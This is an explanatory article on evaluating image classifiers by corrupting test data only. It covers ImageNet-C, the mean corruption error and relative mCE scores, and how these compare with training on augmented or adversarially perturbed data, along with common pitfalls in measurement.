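# Test-time corruption of clean-trained models, compared with training-time augmentation and adversarial training

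## What does it mean to corrupt data only at test time?

Test-time corruption is a way of evaluating machine-learning models. Researchers train a model on ordinary data, freeze it, and then measure its accuracy on test data that they have deliberately degraded, for example with blur, noise or simulated fog. Because the model was not trained on degraded examples, the result gives an idea of how much what it learned depends on conditions staying the same. Most of the work concerns image classification, in which a model (the classifier) assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers often compare test-time corruption with two ways of training for robustness. Training-time augmentation adds distorted pictures to the training data, and adversarial training uses small changes computed to increase the model's error as much as possible.

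Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, gave a photograph of a cat to VGG-16, a sixteen-layer image network that other researchers had already trained. VGG-16 correctly labelled the photograph "Persian Cat". Adding a little random noise to the pixels changed the label to "chow-chow", and blurring the photograph slightly changed it to "toy poodle", both of which are dog breeds. JPEG compression and lower contrast did not change the label.

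A single cat photograph is weak evidence, so they also tested four pretrained networks on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images in 1,000 categories. They distorted the photographs in five ways, each at several strengths. Blur and noise greatly reduced the accuracy of all four networks. With noise at a standard deviation of 90 (pixel values run from 0 to 255), accuracy averaged below 20%, although people can still recognise the pictures easily. Compression had little effect until the JPEG quality setting fell below 10 out of 100.

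### What counts as a corruption

A corruption is a change to an input that leaves the correct label unchanged and is not tailored to the model. A noise pattern chosen specifically to fool VGG-16 is therefore an adversarial perturbation, not a corruption. Fog thick enough to hide the cat in a photo labeled "cat" is not a fair test, because the image no longer supports the label. A corruption's severity is the strength at which the experimenter applies it, usually on a scale from 1 to 5.

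A degraded picture still supports its label if people can recognise what it shows. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested both people and networks on such pictures. Five observers, one of them an author of the paper, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 everyday categories. Three pretrained networks classified pictures from the same pool. At a modest noise level, the observers' accuracy fell from 80.50% on clean pictures to 75.13%, while VGG-16's fell from 89.91% to 44.02%. Five observers is a small sample, but the gap of about thirty points on noisy pictures makes it hard to argue that the noise had removed what identifies the objects. At much higher noise levels, two of the networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, classified nearly every picture as a bottle.

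Corruption is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change; label shift, in which some classes become more or less common; and concept shift, in which the relation between input and label changes. Corruption is a covariate shift, as is the survey's medical example, in which a model trained on one hospital's scans does worse on scans from another hospital's equipment.

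In the hospital case, though, the second hospital is likely to have different patients as well as a different scanner, and either could cause a fall in accuracy. In a corruption test, each degraded picture is a copy of one in the original test set, so the two differ only in the corruption. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 44 classifiers on such pairs and separates "harmful flips" (right on the clean picture, wrong on the corrupted one) from "corrections" (wrong on the clean picture, right on the corrupted one). The fall in accuracy equals the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections, so the two accuracy figures alone cannot show whether a ten-point fall means that 10% of the answers went wrong and none came right, or that 15% went wrong and 5% came right.

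### Average case and worst case

Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its correct label, and P for probability over test examples from the ordinary, uncorrupted distribution. Clean accuracy is then

P( f(x) = y ),

the share of ordinary test examples that the classifier labels correctly. This is how researchers judge most classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, suggested computing a second quantity as well. Take a set C of corruptions, and let c(x) be the input after corruption c. Corruption robustness is

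E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

where E_c stands for the average over the corruptions in C. To estimate it, an experimenter applies one corruption to the whole test set, records the accuracy, does the same for every other corruption, and takes the mean. Wang and colleagues' survey adds a condition to the definition: the training data must contain none of the corruptions in C.

Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a worst case. Let δ be a change to the pixels, ‖δ‖ its size (for instance the largest change to any one pixel) and b a small budget. The quantity is

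P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ b ),

the share of test examples on which no change within the budget produces a wrong label. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it slightly differently, as the minimum over δ of P( f(x + δ) = y ). Read literally, their formula applies one and the same δ to all images, whereas an attacker normally computes a new δ for each image. The version above allows for that.

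Average and worst-case accuracy can differ enormously. Suppose there are 1,000 permitted changes to a picture, and the classifier's answer stays correct under 999 of them. Its accuracy on that picture is 99.9% on average but zero in the worst case. The average is the natural measure for a camera in the rain, because where the drops land doesn't depend on the classifier. For a spam filter or a face-recognition gate, a high average is less reassuring, because somebody may be looking for the one change that causes an error.

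A model's corruption robustness can be lower than its adversarial robustness because the two cover different sets of changes. If the sets were the same, this could not happen, since an average is never lower than a minimum. But heavy fog alters pixels by far more than a typical adversarial budget allows, so a model could withstand every perturbation within the budget and still fail in fog. The average also depends on which corruptions are included, so a list with many kinds of noise favours models that tolerate noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the corruptions in C to be weighted by their approximate frequency in the real world, but nobody knows those frequencies well.

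An experimenter can corrupt a test set once, store the files, and run every model on the same images. But a worst-case perturbation depends on the model, so a proper test has to compute it separately for each one.

### Training and testing conditions

A clean-trained model is one trained on data that nobody deliberately corrupted. Training-time augmentation instead adds transformed copies of the training examples under their original labels, so that the model learns to ignore the transformation. At each step, adversarial training computes a small perturbation that raises the model's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) as much as possible, then trains the model on the perturbed example. Training and test data can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four cases, and the case where both are corrupted needs to be divided further.

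| Training data | Test data | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | How accurate is the model on data like its training data? |
| Clean | Corrupted | Does what the model learned survive a change that was absent from training? |
| Corrupted | Clean | Does training on distorted data cost accuracy on ordinary data? |
| Corrupted | Corrupted, by a corruption used in training | Has the model learned to cope with this corruption? |
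| Corrupted | Corrupted, by a held-out corruption | Does the training carry over to other corruptions? |

"Corrupted" training data usually means a mixture of clean and distorted examples. Adversarial training fits the same rows, with perturbations in place of corruptions.

Test-time corruption means training a model on clean data and testing it on corrupted data. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on recognising handwritten digits, trains all its models on clean digits only and uses corrupted digits only for testing. It applies 15 corruptions at five severities each, which makes 75 additional test sets.

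Researchers can also use the same arrangement to compare ways of training. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained identical image networks on the same clean photographs with three different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. The networks trained with the Muon optimiser had the highest average accuracy on corrupted photographs. None of the networks were trained on the test corruptions, so such training cannot explain the difference. Better accuracy on clean photographs might explain part of it, since classifiers that are more accurate on clean photographs tend to be more accurate on corrupted ones too.

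The split in the last case matters because a good score on corrupted data can come about in two quite different ways. A model that has trained on fog and then does well in fog may have learned about fog and nothing else. *RESBev* (2026), a study of systems that build a bird's-eye view of a scene from camera images, keeps the two results apart. Training uses five disturbances: fog, brightness, lost frames, and two adversarial attacks known as FGSM and PGD. Testing covers those five and five more that never occur in training, namely snow, darkness, noise, a camera crash and a further attack, C&W. (The paper calls all ten "corruptions", a wider use of the word than the one defined above, which leaves attacks out.)

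At least two of the five additional disturbances resemble ones used in training. A camera crash removes information, as lost frames do, and C&W, like PGD, computes a perturbation against the model itself. Strictly, a held-out corruption must therefore be absent from training and must not closely resemble anything used there, though whether two corruptions are closely alike is a matter of judgement.

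"Clean" is also partly a matter of convention. Almost every image classifier is trained on randomly cropped and mirrored pictures, and Hendrycks and Dietterich permit this in their protocol. They also permit training with distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise, although a model trained that way is no longer clean-trained in the sense used here. They discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to declare it. Dodge and Karam point out that two of their four networks, the Caffe reference model and GoogLeNet, had been trained with slight colour noise, yet both still did poorly on noisy pictures. ImageNet photographs are also JPEG files, so any network trained on them has already been exposed to compression, which may be one reason why compression did so little damage.

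Measured robustness can depend on which augmentations a researcher allows in clean training. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that resets a network's early layers to an earlier state during training. To isolate the method's effect, the basic training recipe leaves out two common techniques, AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted versions of a picture, and Mixup, which blends pairs of different pictures. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, a standard network reached 39.2% accuracy and the method reached 43.1%. With strong augmentation added, the method reached 46.5%. Nearly half of the total 7.3-point gain therefore came with the augmentation, so crediting all of it to the method would overstate the method's effect.

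### Origins and current practice

Speech researchers were testing on degraded data well before the image studies. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite collections of noisy test audio from 2000 and 2007. They observe that speech researchers have always focused more on street noise, background chatter and wind than on adversarial audio, because these ordinary noises are everywhere and remain an unsolved problem.

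The comparable studies of image networks date from 2016 and 2017. Besides the two that opened this section, Hosseini and colleagues made Google's commercial image-recognition service fail by adding impulse noise, which looks like scattered salt and pepper. Vasiljevic and colleagues tried further training on blurred pictures as a remedy, and found that training on one type of blur was not enough for others. Each group chose its own distortions and scales. For example, Dodge and Karam used ten strengths of noise, while Geirhos and colleagues used eight, on different pictures and with different categories. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced a common set, ImageNet-C, with 15 corruptions at five severities, partly to stop researchers from picking the distortions that suited them.

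*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example that still uses much the same basic procedure. It proposes a new component for transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many image models. The researchers first trained several versions on clean CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then ran the same trained networks, without retraining or fine-tuning, on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the dataset with 19 corruptions at five severities. The standard transformer's accuracy fell from 71.5% on clean pictures to 68.1% at severity 1, 60.5% at severity 3 and 50.3% at severity 5. Its confidence did not fall to match, so the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy grew from 6.5 to 20.9 percentage points.

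Their main new version was the most accurate at every severity, which they take as evidence that its advantage survives the shift. The advantage does survive, but the lead over the standard transformer shrank from 4.4 points on clean pictures to 1.1 points at severity 5, because the new version lost more accuracy to corruption (24.5 points against 21.2).

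## Why are the corruptions kept out of training?

Researchers keep the test corruptions out of training because those corruptions represent changes that nobody prepared the model for. If a model trained only on clear pictures still recognises cars in fog, then what it learned also works in fog. A model trained on foggy pictures could get the same score without having learned anything that helps in snow.

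Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), who introduced the newer corruption benchmark LAION-C, infer only that a model that performs well on a corruption it has never seen is robust to that corruption. Researchers usually want to conclude that the model's features (the patterns in a picture that it uses to choose a label) carry over to new conditions in general. Success on one new corruption is weak evidence for that, and success on fifteen varied ones is better evidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich say ImageNet-C aims to measure robustness to novel corruptions, which they note people handle well. For example, someone who has never seen a particular Instagram filter can still tell what is in the photograph.

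### An experiment with both kinds of training

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested clean-trained networks on new distortions and then measured what training on distortions changes. The study extends the group's 2017 comparison of people and networks, with the same 16 everyday categories but twelve distortions instead of four, and 82,880 human trials. The distortions are greyscale, inverted colours, low contrast, uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), rotation, phase noise and power equalisation (which both change the picture's spatial frequencies), and three versions of an eidolon, which scrambles the picture's structure. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments. As in 2017, they saw each picture only briefly, followed by a patch of noise meant to limit feedback processing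 in the brain, because the networks have no feedback.

ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all pre-trained on ImageNet, classified the same kinds of picture. These networks choose among 1,000 narrow categories, including over a hundred breeds of dog, so the researchers added up the probabilities of the breeds to get a probability for "dog", and did the same for the other 15 categories. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and inverted colours. People were slightly better with low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation, and clearly better with everything else.

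The researchers then trained versions of ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, from scratch on pictures from the 16 categories. They trained one version on ordinary colour pictures and eight others on a single distortion each, across the range of strengths used in the test. These distortions included salt-and-pepper noise but not the eidolons, which took too long to generate. Where human results were available, the eight networks beat the observers on the distortion they had trained on, mostly by a wide margin. On other distortions, they were sometimes slightly better than the network trained on ordinary pictures and sometimes worse.

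Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white and leaves the rest alone. The two look much alike to people, but the network trained on each kind scored close to chance (6.25%, with 16 categories) on the other. The researchers added both kinds to greyscale pictures with contrast reduced to 30%, so only the noise differed. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that a network can handle salt-and-pepper noise by discounting pure black and white pixels, and this doesn't help when every pixel is slightly wrong.

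Training on more conditions did not solve the problem. Two further networks each trained on every condition except one of the two noises, and did well on everything they had trained on. On the noise left out, they scored 11 to 14%, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. Training on uniform noise plus one other distortion improved some scores, but these networks had trained for twice as long, and a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with the extra time.

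This result is narrower than later papers sometimes make it sound. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), for example, cites it as showing that training on distorted images fails to carry over to unseen types. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, did find some carry-over. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise on half of the pictures in each batch. Its accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. They point out that the 2018 study used far more severe noise than they did. (The reduced contrast adds to this, since the same noise hides more of a faint picture than of a strong one.)

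Even so, the figures from Rusak and colleagues show why it matters to separate familiar corruptions from new ones. Accuracy over all 15 corruptions rose by about ten points, from 39.2% to 49.4%. Three of the 15 are kinds of noise, which implies a rise from roughly 27% to 59% on those three and of about five points on the other twelve. The overall gain is therefore about twice the gain on new corruptions. A network can also learn more narrowly than this. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) describes a network trained entirely on pictures with Gaussian noise of one strength, which overfitted to that strength as well as to the type of noise. Leaving half of each batch clean fixed this.

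### Errors in a few categories

When the pre-trained networks failed in the 2018 study, their answers were concentrated in a few categories. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 called almost every picture a bottle, as AlexNet and GoogLeNet had done in the 2017 study. Under phase noise, it favoured dogs and birds. People's answers remained spread roughly evenly across the 16 categories. Category frequency in the training data does not fully explain the networks' bias.

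Another possible explanation is that a network always gives its highest-scoring answer, so a slight preference for bottles would decide every case. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues sampled a ResNet-50's answers at random in proportion to its scores, and flattened the scores until the answers were as evenly spread as people's. With this change, the network's accuracy dropped below 10% at a noise level where people were right 75% of the time. The confidence of all three pre-trained networks also rose again at some of the higher levels of uniform noise, so low confidence would not have been a reliable warning.

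This bias matters for test design because a network that always answers "bottle" would score 50% and look fairly robust on a test set in which half the pictures show bottles. Here the 16 categories were equally common, so the same network would be right only once in 16 pictures.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin reanalysed the 2018 data in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026). They found that the category that attracts the most errors changes with the distortion, so "bottle" is not a general default, and that it changes more for networks than for people. On average, the networks' above-chance errors fall on about five categories and people's on about six, but the networks put far more of theirs into the most popular one. The researchers found similarly lopsided errors in 15 more recent systems. Networks trained on distortions had weaker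 biases than the pre-trained ones, but they still did not make errors like people's, which consist of many slight confusions across many pairs of categories. Matching human accuracy on a corruption, as the specialised networks did, is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises the pictures as people do.

### Conditions for a valid test

A test on corrupted pictures supports the inference only if the pictures' labels are still correct, the corruption is new to the model, and enough signal remains to solve the task.

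Whether a corruption preserves the label depends on the task. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when turned upside down, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. Experimenters can check that the label survives by considering how the corruption works (noise does not add objects, for instance) and by asking people what the corrupted pictures show. The original pictures need checking too, because if a picture also contains an object from another category and the main object is hard to see, naming the other object is a defensible answer. Li and colleagues checked theirs by hand and excluded any that contained such a second object.

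Checking that a corruption is new means going through the training data and every alteration made to them during training. This is feasible for networks trained on ImageNet, but much harder for models trained on enormous web collections, which already contain blurred and noisy pictures. It is harder to check whether training included something similar to a corruption than whether it included the corruption itself. *BIRD* (2025) trains "teacher" networks on the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions, then tests the "student" networks that learn from them on four extra ones: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The teachers never train on these four, but they do train on three other kinds of noise and four other kinds of blur. Success on speckle noise is therefore weaker evidence than success on something unlike any of the 15. Judging similarity by eye is also unreliable, as the two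 noises in the 2018 study show. A stricter approach is to leave out a whole family of corruptions, as Rusak and colleagues do when they report accuracy without the noise corruptions.

Information about the test can also reach a model when none of its training images contain the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues chose the noise strength that gave the best accuracy on ImageNet-C, so they selected their model partly on the data they then used to evaluate it. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide the four spare corruptions as a separate validation set for such choices.

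Training differences that seem unrelated to the test corruptions can also affect the results. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) found that three versions of SimCLR, a network that learns from unlabelled pictures, did unusually well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass pictures. The advantage came from the colour changes and blurring used in SimCLR's training rather than from learning without labels, since ordinary networks trained with labels and the same alterations did just as well. The alterations did not include noise, so checking the training only for the test corruptions would not have revealed the cause.

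Researchers can use human observers to check that enough signal remains in the image. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) examined human results for 65 combinations of distortion and strength in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, and accuracy was significantly above chance in 54 of them. They suggest that the other eleven leave little or no recognisable information in the picture, so a model's failure there is of less interest.

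If human observers recognise the corrupted pictures, signal clearly remains. Their failure is weaker evidence that the signal is gone, because a network may find signal that they miss. The specialised networks in the 2018 study beat people on the distortions they had trained on. The study has no human data for salt-and-pepper noise, only an informal judgement that people would do about as well as with uniform noise.

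Another difficulty, according to Xu and colleagues, is that people have no fixed set of training data, so nobody can say exactly which corruptions are new to them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the observers in their 2018 study had certainly never encountered many of its exact distortions, so the human results show that a high level of generalisation is possible. This argument is convincing for eidolons and phase noise, but less so for blur, which people see all their lives.

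Training a network on the test corruption is a second way to check whether the task can be solved. The specialised network reached 70% accuracy, so at least that much of the task was solvable. Li and colleagues make the same check for LAION-C, though they think their trained network probably relies on cues that people would not use.

Neither check requires people to do better than the models, and the advantage people had in 2018 no longer holds against the best models. In the 2021 study, which compared 90 observers with 52 models, the best models matched or exceeded people on most of 17 sets of altered pictures. Li and colleagues report that the best models match or beat the best observers on LAION-C. The largest gains in 2021 came from training on many more pictures, so it is less certain that the corruptions were new to those models.

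### What a failure can mean

A clean-trained model may fail on a corruption because it relies on fragile features, such as a fine texture that noise covers up. It may also fail because the corruption has destroyed the information it needs. Or the useful features may survive, but the corruption shifts the range of values inside the network, so later layers respond to them incorrectly.

Destroyed information cannot fully explain the near-chance scores on noise in the 2018 study, because the specialised network, which was trained on noise, classified pictures with the same noise far more accurately. Its accuracy also shows that the architecture can learn the task. But the near-chance scores could still come from either fragile features or a mismatch inside the network, since training on noise could repair both. A low score alone is therefore not enough to conclude that a model learned the wrong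 features.

### Why not train on the corruption?

A company that runs cameras on a foggy road knows about the fog, so it should train its model on foggy pictures. The 2018 results support this, since networks trained on a distortion handled it better than people did, and a single network could learn eight conditions at once. For this company, accuracy in fog after training on fog is more useful to know than the accuracy of a clean-trained model.

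Testing a model on corruptions left out of its training is meant to show how it handles changes that nobody has listed. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a carnival, where people can recognise objects through confetti even if they have never seen confetti before. They argue that a self-driving car should be able to do the same, and that nobody can train it on every possible distortion because the number is unlimited.

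Networks train on a limited number of photographs and still recognise new ones, so they might also learn from a limited number of corruptions how to handle others. Only experiments can show whether they do. The networks that trained on everything except one kind of noise hardly managed it, while Rusak and colleagues had moderate success. In both cases, accuracy was much higher on the corruptions used in training than on the new ones, and testing only on the former would not have shown how well the training carried over. A developer who trains on corruptions therefore needs to hold some back for testing, just as one who trains only on clean pictures does.

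## How is corruption robustness scored?

Researchers usually score corruption robustness by running a trained model on ImageNet-C and comparing its errors with those of an older network, AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying its 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images, which researchers keep out of training and use to check accuracy. The corruptions fall into four groups:

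- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of the 15 corruptions imitate effects seen in real pictures. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, for example, and motion blur when a camera moves quickly. Some, such as fog, also vary from picture to picture at the same severity. The 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are these 15 and the four that ImageNet-C sets aside for validation.

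The rules of ImageNet-C discourage training on the test corruptions, and Mu and Gilmer (2019) measured in *MNIST-C* how much doing so raises a score. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and then on 31 corruptions, and it averaged 98.0% accuracy on those same corruptions. When they left one corruption out of the further training and tested on that one, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7% on average.

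### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of pictures with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. Write err(f, c, s) for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

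CE_c = Σ_s err(f, c, s) / Σ_s err(AlexNet, c, s),

where Σ_s adds up the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE_c. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

The division also determines how much each corruption counts. A drop of one percentage point in a model's average error on brightness lowers its corruption error there by 1.8 points, while the same drop on impulse noise lowers it by only 1.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any other reference model would work, but scores based on different references are not comparable.

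A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any kind of picture. To measure how much corruption adds, the relative corruption error subtracts the clean error first:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s [err(f, c, s) − err(f, clean)] / Σ_s [err(AlexNet, c, s) − err(AlexNet, clean)].

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions. The example below uses the real clean errors of AlexNet (the reference) and ResNet-50 (the model), but invented errors on corrupted pictures.

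| Error rate (%) | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Average, severities 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 43.5 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 79 |
| Model | 23.9 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 90 | 64 |
| Model's lead | 19.6 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The model's corruption errors add up to 320 and the reference's to 395, so the corruption error is 320/395 = 81%. The relative version first subtracts five times the clean error from each sum. This leaves 320 − 119.5 = 200.5 for the model and 395 − 217.5 = 177.5 for the reference, a ratio of 113%.

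The model therefore has a lower error rate than the reference at every severity, but corruption raises its error rate more (by 40.1 points on average, against 35.5). This happens whenever a model's lead over the reference shrinks under corruption but doesn't disappear. Here the lead shrinks from 19.6 points on clean data to an average of 15 on corrupted data.

Either score can mislead when used alone. A model that guesses at random is equally bad on clean and corrupted pictures, so its relative mCE is zero, which looks perfect. If a corruption were so severe that both models got everything wrong, the more accurate model's error would rise more because it started lower. With the clean errors above, its relative corruption error would be 135%, even though both models did equally badly on the corrupted pictures.

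### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich used the two scores to test whether image networks had become more robust as they improved. All the networks in the table below were trained on ImageNet without the test corruptions.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
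| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50's mCE is far better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE is slightly worse. The published figures imply that ResNet-50 mislabels about 61% of corrupted pictures and AlexNet about 79%. This 18-point gap is close to the 19.6-point gap on clean pictures, so nearly all of ResNet-50's improvement on corrupted pictures could have come from its higher general accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness in itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

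This conclusion assumes that each point of clean accuracy should bring one point of accuracy on corrupted pictures. Later work on effective robustness instead uses many models to estimate the expected gain. The conclusion also doesn't hold for every design. ResNeXt-50 is only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but has a much lower mCE and relative mCE. DenseNet-121 also does better than ResNet-50 on both measures, despite being less accurate on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute these improvements to the way the networks combine features from different layers or branches, and to the greater size of the largest ones.

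The relative mCE is also sensitive to corruptions that hardly affect the reference model, because it divides by that model's loss of accuracy, which is then small. In an extreme case from *MNIST-C*, brightening the digits lowers the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's reference network by only 1.9 points but that of an adversarially trained network by 53.8, which gives a relative corruption error of over 2,800%. The adversarially trained network's relative mCE is 449%, and brightness alone accounts for 189 of those points. Its average loss of accuracy over all 15 corruptions is about 2.3 times the reference network's, much less than 449% suggests.

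Scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large network trained on unlabeled pictures. With the network frozen and a linear classifier trained on top, it reached 88.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet and a score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C. The paper's table labels this score only as "lower is better". If it is an mCE, the error on corrupted pictures is roughly 15%, about 4 points above the clean error; if it is a plain error rate, the rise is 8 points. Either rise is far smaller than ResNet-50's, which is about 37 points.

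ImageNet-C still separates models with similar accuracy on clean images. In the same comparison, SigLIP 2 had 89.1% clean accuracy but scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C. However, the corruptions may not be new to models trained on so many images.

### Stability from one frame to the next

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure whether a recogniser's predictions stay stable as an image gradually changes. For example, a stop sign grows slightly larger in each frame from a moving car's camera, and a recogniser whose predictions keep changing is of little use there even if most of them are right. ImageNet-P turns each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of gradual change, such as rotation, brightening and a shift of one pixel at a time.

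The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the model's answer changes. For m sequences of n frames each, it is

FP = (number of frames whose answer differs from the previous frame's) / (m(n − 1)).

In the noise sequences, each frame is a separate alteration of the clean picture, so the model's prediction for each frame is compared with its prediction for the clean picture rather than the previous frame. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten changes.

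When images of an object gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18's prediction changed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time, or nearly five times over 30 steps. AlexNet's prediction changed 23.5% of the time, so ResNet-18's flip rate relative to AlexNet is 66%. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a lower mean flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%), so stability and accuracy under corruption are different properties.

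Stability is only useful alongside accuracy, because a network that gives every picture the same label never changes its answer. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested a pair of networks in which a small one answers when its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise passes the picture to a larger one. On CIFAR-10-P, the small-picture counterpart of ImageNet-P, weather changes reduced the rate of flips by 67%. But accuracy also fell, from 92.2% on clean pictures to between 80% and 85% across the groups of changes. The pair became more stable partly because the small network answered more pictures itself, including some that it got wrong.

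### Measurement errors

Hendrycks and Dietterich state that they saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture labelled "Gaussian noise" also contains some JPEG compression. This compression can greatly affect accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained an Inception v3 network on noisy pictures and tested it on Gaussian noise at severity 5. It reached 57% accuracy when they added the noise in memory but only 10% on the released files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

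The compression can also hide most of the benefit of training on noise. Across all severities of Gaussian noise, this training improved accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the released files. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore scores most corruptions twice, once in memory and once from the files.

Another source of error is testing only one copy of each network. Training depends on a random seed, which determines chance choices such as the network's starting weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports results for 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds. Clean accuracy hardly varied, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated pictures at severity 5, the mean was 19.7% and the standard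 deviation 2.4 points. If two training methods were compared using one copy of each, a three-point gap could therefore come from the seeds alone and easily be mistaken for an improvement.

Clean accuracy hardly predicted which copies did well on corrupted pictures, so picking the copy with the best clean accuracy wouldn't help. The variation is less of a problem for the mCE, which averages over 15 corruptions, than for a single corruption. A copy that did well on one corruption was not reliably better on others, so much of the variation should cancel out in the average. The variation did not disappear with larger models. Among 30 copies of a network pre-trained on 300 million pictures, the standard deviation was again 0.1 points on clean pictures, but 1.9 on low-contrast ones.

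Error bars do not necessarily cover this variation. In Mitra and colleagues' study, for instance, the error bars show variation between corruptions, not between training runs. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representations, does use five seeds for its tests on Gaussian and shot noise.

The mCE also leaves out calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It counts an error made with 99% confidence the same as one made with 30%, although a user could catch the second by ignoring uncertain answers. Mitra and colleagues tested a pair of networks in which the small network's confidence determines which pictures it passes to the large one. With mild noise on CIFAR-10-C, the large network was still 84% accurate and the small one 67%. But the small network's confidence had become a poor guide to which pictures to pass on,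 which the two error rates alone would not have revealed. The researchers estimate that this kept the pair from recovering about 19 points of accuracy.

### What an average leaves out

A model's average accuracy can improve while its accuracy on an important type of corruption gets much worse. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised a network's average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures but lowered its accuracy on the most severe loss of contrast to 55.3%, from 85.7% with clean training. Anyone planning to use the network in fog or at dusk would need to see the low-contrast result separately.

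Averaging over severities has a similar drawback, since a single average may describe neither mild nor severe corruption well. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for systems that count people in pictures, reports results for each of its 23 corruptions at three severities. When distant parts of the scene were out of focus, performance worsened by 17.71% at the lowest severity and by 181.89% at the highest.

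The highest severity may not be a fair test. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often obscures the object. If no model can recognise the pictures, they add nearly the same number of errors to the numerator and denominator of the corruption error, which pushes it towards 100%. In the invented example, dropping severity 5 would improve the corruption error from 81% to 77%.

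The same severity level can mean different things for different corruptions, since benchmark designers choose the strengths separately for each one. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) proposes a common way to interpret severity, based on measurable effects on the image. Even if severities were comparable, an unweighted average over 15 corruptions would not reflect how often each occurs in practice.

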